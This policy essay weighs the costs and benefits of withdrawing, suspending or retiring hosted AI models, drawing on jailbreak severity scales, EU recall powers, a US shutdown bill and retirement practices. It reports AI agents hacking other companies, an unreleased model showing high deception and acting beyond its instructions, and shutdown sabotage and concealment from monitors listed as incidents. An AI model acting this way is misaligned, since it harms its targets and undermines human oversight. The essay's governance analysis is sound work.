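Suppose 10,000 businesses depend on a model, and each one without a tested substitute loses $200 a day while the model is unavailable. If 20% have a substitute, the other 8,000 lose a total of $1.6 million a day. If 90% have one, the remaining 1,000 lose $200,000 a day.

The provider has to compare what a withdrawal would cost customers with the harm it would prevent. Suppose the provider estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance each day that someone will use the model to cause $1 billion of damage, an average of $1 million a day. Withdrawing the model would then cost more than it saves if 20% of customers have a substitute, and much less than it saves if 90% do, even though the model is equally dangerous in both cases.

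A partial restriction changes the comparison. Suppose that the provider could prevent 80% of the expected harm by turning off one feature that 5% of customers need, and that those customers are as likely as the others to have a substitute.

| Response | Harm avoided per day | Cost per day if 20% have a substitute | Net benefit | Cost per day if 90% have a substitute | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
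| Turn off the feature | $800,000 | $80,000 | $720,000 | $10,000 | $790,000 |
| Withdraw the model | $1,000,000 | $1,600,000 | −$600,000 | $200,000 | $800,000 |

If few customers are prepared, turning off the feature is clearly better. If most are prepared, a full withdrawal is slightly better, because it removes the remaining $200,000 of expected harm at an extra cost of $190,000.

These conclusions depend on the estimate of harm, which is much less certain than the cost. If the daily chance of an attack were 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000, withdrawal would be worthwhile in both cases, and there is no long record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate that chance. The estimate should also include only harm that withdrawal would prevent. If nine in ten attackers would switch to another model, the benefit falls to $100,000 a day, and withdrawal isn't worthwhile in either case. Anthropic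 made essentially this argument in defence of Fable 5.

The sum leaves out much of what customers could lose. It treats a tested substitute as free, although the substitute may cost more or give worse answers. It also sets every customer's loss at $200, although a clinic might lose something that can't be measured in money. It doesn't include people who are attached to a model, like some of GPT-4o's users.

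It also leaves out who bears each loss. A business that builds on a model chooses to risk losing it, and the provider can refund some of the cost. The victims of an attack may never have used the model.

Finally, a provider can restore a hosted model after a false alarm, but it can't take back instructions the model has given for a biological weapon. This is a good reason to suspend a model before the evidence is complete if the possible harm is severe. Even in the badly prepared case, where a three-day suspension costs $4.8 million, that would be worth paying for a 1 in 200 chance of preventing the billion-dollar attack.

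### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Providers and governments could argue less about each case if they agreed in advance on what counts as serious. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. The scale uses the four criteria that Anthropic proposed after the Fable 5 dispute.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Ability gained | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
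| Breadth | It helps with a narrow kind of attack | It helps with many kinds |
| Ease of turning it into an attack | It takes skill and many attempts | It works on the first or second attempt |
| Ease of discovery | It requires specialist knowledge | It is already well known and online |

Anthropic's example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks. The company promises to start putting preliminary protections in place as soon as it confirms a case that severe, and it is setting up a team to monitor reports around the clock. But its June outline doesn't include a score at which a provider should suspend or withdraw a model, and none of the criteria accounts for those who depend on the model.

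The first criterion also makes the scale a poor guide for the industry. If eight models can all help an attacker write the same exploit, each provider can give its own jailbreak a low score because the other seven models offer the same help. A low score is reasonable when a provider is deciding whether to withdraw one model, since attackers could use another. But nobody would be responsible for deciding whether all eight need stronger protections.

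OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" capability threshold for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework, the company's internal policy on dangerous abilities. With the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still released it on 3 September 2026, with stronger protections. Like Anthropic's promise, this approach keeps a model available as long as the protections work, which suits those who depend on it but leaves open what happens if the protections fail.

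### The EU's power to order a recall

The EU's AI Act distinguishes withdrawal from recall. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*, withdrawing an AI system means preventing a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recalling it means getting it back from the organisations that use it, taking it out of service or disabling it. A withdrawal in this narrow sense resembles a yank because it might not affect existing users, while a recall is meant to reach them too.

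These definitions apply to AI systems. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Under AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, the European Commission may, "where necessary and appropriate", ask a provider to restrict such a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission may first hold talks with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and take no further action.

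Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes withdrawal and recall as measures for the most extreme case. Article 93 doesn't mention the people who depend on a model or require that they be notified, though the Commission could consider them when it decides what is appropriate.

The Commission has had these powers since 2 August 2026 and can fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Three weeks later, its AI Office sent providers their first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 11 September, after several incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*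 (Cornelißen, 2026) noted that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before.

In October, *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Euronews report that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked other companies. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers this. None of these steps has taken a model away from its users, so it remains unclear how the Commission would treat those who depend on a model if it were recalled.

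### Shutdown bills in the United States

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut down every copy they controlled. It would also have required them to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, such as power or water supplies.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, takes up the idea of graded responses and uses the term "deployment corrections". It would cover AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, if a company offering them to others earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would have to write rules requiring these companies to be able to cut off individual accounts or shut down a whole system.

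When writing the rules, the department would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and whether to also require less drastic measures, including moving operations that depend on a model to a backup or an earlier version. These provisions address the right problem, but the department could consider such measures and still not require them.

The department could order an emergency shutdown only after deciding that a covered incident had occurred. Covered incidents include a model sabotaging an instruction to shut it down, concealing its actions from a monitor, or behaving in an unintended way that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million of damage. The company would have to notify users as far as practicable and preserve the model's weights, which would make it possible to restore the model later. Defying an order could cost the company $20 million a day.

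The company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the department would have five days to answer. The order would stay in force during that time, and if the department didn't answer, the request would count as refused. In the badly prepared case above, waiting a week would cost customers $11.2 million. The bill lets the company appeal, including to a federal court, but gives its customers no such right, which would leave them in much the same position as Cool Kids Club under npm's rule.

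The bill probably wouldn't have covered the Fable 5 dispute. Nobody had reported deaths, major damage or a loss of control. Fable 5 was also three days old, so it had no revenue from the previous year. Unless the department counted earlier Claude models as the same technology or changed the definition, a dangerous new model could fall outside the law until the following year.

The bill may not cover the incident that preceded it either. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing and applies only to systems that companies offer to others, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that the break-in began in a test and involved an unreleased model. In late November the bill was still in committee, although its lead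 sponsor, Ted Lieu, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

### Should a government order a withdrawal?

Unlike providers, governments don't lose customers when they order a shutdown. They can also restrict several companies' models at once, so that the most cautious company doesn't lose business to its rivals, and they may know about threats that a provider can't see. If a jailbreak let anyone attack a power grid, a government that waited for a full written report could act too late.

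The order against Fable 5 shows what can go wrong. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls it the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds. Anthropic says the evidence was only verbal. It also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation later tested its old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. The centre is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. If Anthropic has described the findings accurately, the department might have acted differently had it consulted these researchers first.

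The order also applied only to Anthropic, even though rival models could reportedly produce the same exploit. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" in February, after the company refused to supply a model without guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. This doesn't prove that the June order was unfair, but without a published standard, outsiders had no good way to tell.

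An order like this can also create legal work for dependents. Greenberg Traurig warned companies that they might have to stop foreign employees from reaching the models indirectly, through internal tools or automated agents. It also advised them to check customer contracts and industry regulations before switching to another model. A business with a good substitute could therefore still not be free to use it immediately.

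*Fable's Return and Fallout* questions whether governments should intervene in model releases at all, because large companies might shape the rules so that only a few models get through. If governments do intervene, it calls for a predictable and fair process. Anthropic also wants binding rules that apply equally to every frontier developer. Such rules would benefit Anthropic, but they would also benefit customers, who could plan for a shutdown more easily if they knew what might cause one.

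The need for speed can justify a short suspension on thin evidence. It is a much weaker justification for keeping Fable 5 unavailable for 19 days, because the government had plenty of time to put its reasons in writing. A law could make emergency orders expire after a few days unless the government published its reasons, leaving out any details that would help attackers. The government could still act the same evening, and customers would know sooner whether to wait or move to another model.

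### Cancelling a model before release

Dependents are much less of an obstacle if a company finds the danger before it releases the model. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that the model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked it to do without checking with them.

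GPT-6.1 Astra had no outside dependents, so cancelling it broke nobody's product, and the harm to existing dependents in the comparison above would be zero. OpenAI gave up the expected sales, and customers missed whatever improvements the model would have brought, but they could keep using the models they already had.

However, a model kept inside the company can still do harm. Fortune (2026) reported that another unreleased OpenAI model had played a key role in the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI has since deactivated that model.

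## Which parts of npm's rule could model developers adopt?

A company can freely cancel an unreleased model like GPT-6.1 Astra, and npm gives package authors some of the same freedom for 72 hours after publication. That window is one part of npm's policy, and a model developer could adopt some parts without others.

### A trial period after release

A new model can have millions of users on its first day, but the suspension of Fable 5 showed that trying a model is different from depending on it. It therefore seems reasonable to let providers withdraw a model freely for a short period after release, as long as customers know about this period before they start building.

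Previews already work somewhat like this. Microsoft typically sets a preview's earliest retirement date about 90 days after launch and advises customers not to use it in live products. OpenAI gives similar advice about business-critical work. But Google says developers may use its previews in production, so the label means different things at different companies.

Customers build on previews anyway, because a preview is often the best model they can get. A provider could exploit this by calling every new model a preview for a year to avoid giving normal notice. The trial therefore needs a fixed end date. Before customers first use the model, the provider should tell them that date and which model they can return to if it withdraws the new one.

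npm's 72-hour window is probably too short for models. A broken package often crashes a program at once, whereas a model's faults may appear only after many people have talked to it, as with GPT-4o's sycophantic update. A two-week window would catch more of these faults, but more people would have built on the model by then. To protect them, the provider should keep the previous model running throughout the window. OpenAI instead removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it introduced GPT-5.

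### Counting dependents

A provider could use its own usage records in place of npm's count of public packages. Anthropic lets customers export their usage by model and by API key (the code that identifies a customer's program), so it has the data. Counting every account that called a model in the past 13 months would include private businesses like Cool Kids Club, as well as a clinic that uses the model once a year.

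But if the count could block a retirement, customers could easily inflate it. Barking Iguana's study guide for developers prices continued access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models, at $6 per million tokens sent and $30 per million received. Even at those rates, a customer could send 20 tokens and receive one back each day for 90 days for less than two cents. All 6,270 accounts that posted under #keep4o could have done the same for about $85 between them. A higher threshold would make this more expensive but would also exclude the clinic.

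Amazon's cloud company, AWS, uses price to find out who needs an old model. Under AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, which covers models launched on Bedrock before 7 September 2026, many models enter a "public extended access" period before retirement. Active customers can keep using the model for at least three more months, but should expect to pay more. The higher price discourages people who don't really need the model, but also shuts out some who do, such as a student repeating an experiment. The model's developer sets the price and could make it too high for the extension to be useful.

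Model developers could use a count of dependents to decide when to give longer notice, offer an extension or call customers who may not have seen the announcement. They shouldn't let the count block a retirement. Customers who gamed it would then gain some extra time, but they couldn't keep a model running forever.

### One name for one model

On 6 May 2025 Google released an updated preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The previous preview had the date 03-25 in its name, so developers who requested it could reasonably think they had pinned that version. But Kilpatrick (2025) announced in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* that the old name "now points to" the new version, 05-06, and that developers didn't need to do anything.

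Some developers discovered the change only when their software went wrong. In *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a paying customer described spending hours looking for a mistake in their own code. They had requested model version 03-25 and received a response labeled 05-06. Weeks later, Google emailed customers about the end of 05-06. One customer, who believed they were still using 03-25, asked in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 03-25 discontinue plan* what would happen to it.

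These complaints don't prove that the new version was worse overall. Google reported that it was better at coding and made fewer errors when calling outside tools. But other developers in *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, who had pinned a version to avoid unexpected changes, reported that their tests were failing or that their work comparing legal texts no longer gave good results.

Google could apparently still run the original March model. Developers in the thread compared the two names on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, using settings that make a model's answers as repeatable as possible. The answers, token counts and token probabilities all differed, so Vertex was probably still serving the March model under the name that led to the May model on the Gemini API. A reply in *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?* confirms that the May name was later redirected too, to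 gemini-2.5-pro.

Both versions were previews, for which Google makes weaker promises. Even for stable models, Google promises only that they "usually don't change". It gives two weeks' notice by email before it changes the model behind an alias such as gemini-flash-latest. People who use these aliases, which are meant to change, therefore now get more warning than people who pinned 03-25 did.

Microsoft's rule is better. A model's weights are fixed once it is generally available, and security patches to the software that runs it don't affect its answers. Other providers should adopt this part of npm's policy almost unchanged. A name that identifies a fixed version should always refer to the same weights, and an alias should have a name that makes it obvious it can later point to a different version.

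The main objection is that programs will fail when the fixed version disappears. Microsoft deals with this by letting customers with standard deployments choose in advance whether to upgrade when a new default model arrives, upgrade only when the old one retires, or never upgrade and let the program stop working. An upgrade or a failure is acceptable if the customer chose it.

Safety filters are harder to fit into this rule. The May 2025 update also appeared to break the settings that let developers allow sensitive content. Techzine's *Google's new AI model harms victim support* describes developer Jack Darcy's platform, which helped survivors of sexual violence turn their accounts into structured reports for legal purposes. After the update, Gemini blocked this material whatever settings Darcy chose, and users got stuck during intake interviews with clients. Google said it was aware of the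 report but didn't explain the cause, so Darcy couldn't tell whether the filter, the model or both had changed.

Requiring a new model name for every filter change would cause the problems that Anthropic avoided by keeping Fable 5's name. A better rule would have developers give the filter its own version number and include both the model and filter versions in each response. Anthropic already dates versions of its API separately from its models. The API version dated 21 October 2026 rejects the `temperature` setting for every model, while earlier versions reject it only for newer models.

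A version number for the filter wouldn't have restored Darcy's service, but it could have shown what changed. Providers may update filters too often for customers to test each update, so they should reserve advance notice for larger changes, such as one that stops a documented setting from working. Emergency changes would be exempt from advance notice.

### Warnings that programs can read

npm shows its warning during installation, but AI providers rely mainly on email to the account holder. Kim points out that the account holder may be a contractor, in which case the people who run the application never see the warning.

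A warning in each response would reach the application itself. Web responses include headers, labelled lines that software reads and users don't normally see. Two standard headers already exist for this purpose. *The Deprecation HTTP Response Header Field* (Dalal and Wilde, 2025) defines one for the date when a service becomes deprecated. Like npm's warning, it doesn't change how the service works. *The Sunset HTTP Header Field* (Wilde, 2019) defines another for the date when the service is likely to stop responding.

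Anthropic deprecated Claude Opus 4.5 on 23 November 2026 and plans to retire it on 22 January 2027. In these headers, the two dates would look like this:

```
Deprecation: @1795392000
Sunset: Fri, 22 Jan 2027 00:00:00 GMT
```

The first number counts the seconds since the beginning of 1970. A customer's software could compare the second date with today's and raise an alarm 60 days before the shutdown.

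However, the standard headers describe a web address, and providers often use one address for many models, with the model's name inside the request. Read literally, the two lines above could mean that Anthropic was closing the whole service. Dalal and Wilde let a provider define a wider meaning in its documentation, but warn that software that isn't programmed with that definition won't apply it. A provider would therefore need to add a header that names the model.

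Few programs would notice these headers today. API Evangelist, a site that catalogues programming interfaces, found only six providers that declare Sunset. Developers may also miss or ignore warnings. Kim cites research in which Java developers largely ignored deprecation warnings, and many of codecov's users on PyPI missed its warnings. More developers might notice if providers' official software printed the warning by default. Developers can also have an automated test fail when a shutdown is near. Kim suggests one that checks a program's model names against providers' published schedules, which doesn't require headers.

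The wording matters too. In Microsoft's documentation, a "deprecated" model still works for existing customers, but in the status field that programs read, "Deprecated" means the model has already retired. A program that waited for that status before warning its users would warn them too late.

Providers should send warnings both by email and in a header. Email reaches people who can set aside time and money for a switch, while a header can alert a team that never received the email.

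### Closing a model to new customers

A provider can do something similar to yanking by closing a model to new customers while existing ones keep access. Several companies already do this, but they define "existing customer" differently.

| Provider and service | When it closes to new customers | Who can still use it | When it ends for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, generally available models | Usually 12 months after launch | Any subscription that has ever deployed that version | Usually 18 months after launch |
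| AWS, models launched since 7 September 2026 | When AWS gives notice of retirement | Existing customers, who may lose access after 15 days without use | 6 months or 45 days after the notice |
| OpenAI, creating fine-tuned models | 7 May 2026 | At first, anyone who had fine-tuned before; from 2 July, only those who had used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days | 6 January 2027 |

The 15-day limit in AWS's *Model lifecycle* doesn't suit occasional users. A company that runs a report every 30 days could lose access between reports, months before the announced retirement. Microsoft's rule protects that company because one past deployment is enough to keep access. But the rule applies to each subscription separately, so a hospital that opened a new subscription for a second clinic couldn't use the first clinic's model there.

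Closing a model to new users early stops more people from building on something that will soon disappear. It does little to help existing customers move, and most of the late developers Kim found were presumably existing customers. It also shuts out many researchers who want to repeat someone else's work, because they will be new to the model.

On balance, this approach is worth adopting for ordinary retirements, with an exception for researchers. The provider should count anyone who has used the model in the past 13 months as an existing customer. This approach is much less useful when a model is dangerous, because an attacker may already have an account.

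### Who could decide besides the provider?

npm could overrule Koçulu, but the provider of a closed model writes its own retirement policy, decides whether it has followed it, and frees up chips when the model goes. When OpenAI gave three months' notice for GPT-4o instead of six, its customers had no equivalent of npm to appeal to.

Cloud companies come closest, because they often keep models available after the developer has retired them. Anthropic shut down Claude 3 Haiku on its own service on 20 April 2026. Existing Google Cloud customers could use it until 23 August, according to Google Cloud's *Model deprecations (MaaS)*. AWS kept it in most regions until 10 September. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, but AWS plans to keep it until 8 April 2027.

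A customer has to be on the cloud service already to benefit from this. Anthropic announced Sonnet 4.5's retirement on 30 September, and AWS closed the model to new customers on 8 October, so anyone who wanted to switch to AWS for the extra months had eight days to do it.

Cloud companies also have limited power to resist a developer. AWS revoked access to Fable 5 when Anthropic asked it to. For OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, AWS follows OpenAI's retirement terms, including the exceptions for safety and compliance.

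Large customers can protect themselves by contract. AWS lets customers arrange privately with a model's developer to keep access after the model is retired, and a customer with enough bargaining power could ask for a minimum period of availability, or for compensation if the model is withdrawn sooner. A small business or a person attached to GPT-4o has little chance of negotiating such terms.

Developers could also use escrow, in which an outside organisation holds a copy of the weights and may use it only under agreed conditions, such as the provider's bankruptcy. Escrow would cover the closure of Anthropic itself, which the company's promise to preserve its models leaves out. But the organisation would need chips and software to run the model, and its copy would give thieves another target. The organisation would also need to refuse customers' requests for a model that the provider had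 withdrawn as dangerous. Escrow makes most sense for ordinary models that important services rely on, and the organisation should run the model for customers without giving them the weights.

Regulators could require notice before a model is withdrawn without ruling on each withdrawal. API Evangelist notes that EU payment rules require banks to give other companies notice and a testing period before changing the interfaces those companies use. A similar duty on AI providers would help small customers as well as large ones. It wouldn't settle whether a claimed emergency was real, so an independent reviewer should check the evidence after the provider has acted, because waiting for a review could leave a dangerous model running.

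### A worked rule for an imaginary model

Suppose a provider releases a hosted model called Larch on 1 March 2027. Its fixed name is larch-2027-03-01, and each response also gives the version of its safety filter, initially filter 1. The provider's previous model is called Hazel.

| Date | What the provider does | What customers can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | Releases Larch on trial and states that it may withdraw the model freely until 15 March | Try Larch and return to Hazel if necessary |
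| 15 March 2027 | Ends the trial and promises to keep Larch until at least 1 September 2028 | Build products on Larch |
| 1 March 2028 | Announces retirement on 1 September, closes Larch to new customers, and starts warning by email and in responses | Test other models; researchers can still apply for access |
| 1 June 2028 | Recommends a replacement and calls customers who seem unprepared | Turn off Larch on their own account for a day to see what breaks |
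| 1 September 2028 | Retires Larch and keeps the weights | Get an error, or the fallback they chose in advance |

The provider waits until June to recommend a replacement because a model recommended earlier may no longer be the best available when customers switch. Microsoft gives the same reason for choosing a replacement 90 to 120 days before a model's retirement.

The provider also sells a few hours of access a week until 1 March 2029, at a price it published when it released Larch. Suppose a clinic uses Larch every January to translate its emergency instructions. The clinic last did so in January 2028, so it counts as an existing customer when the provider closes Larch to new customers. It can pay for one session in January 2029, or have a human translator check the replacement's work before then.

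Now suppose that in November 2027, months before the planned announcement, a researcher shows that Larch can help someone attack a water-treatment plant. The attack requires Larch to run code, so the provider's head of security turns off code execution the same evening, without first counting how many customers use it. Most customers can still get text answers.

The next day, the researcher gets around the restriction, and the head of security suspends Larch. Customers who chose Hazel as their fallback get answers labelled with Hazel's name. Everyone else gets a "model suspended" error with a link to daily updates. The provider uses its account records to identify hospitals and utilities, and calls them first.

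The provider must, within three days, publish its reasons, leaving out details that would help an attacker, and send the full evidence to an independent reviewer. The reviewer has four more days to decide whether the evidence justified the suspension. If a stronger filter solves the problem, Larch returns under the same name with filter 2. If the provider has to retrain the model, the new version gets a new name and the old name keeps returning an error.

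If the reviewer finds there was no emergency, the provider must either restore Larch or pay customers' switching costs for the notice period they should have had. This means the provider doesn't have to run a model it still considers dangerous, but it can't save money by calling an ordinary retirement an emergency.
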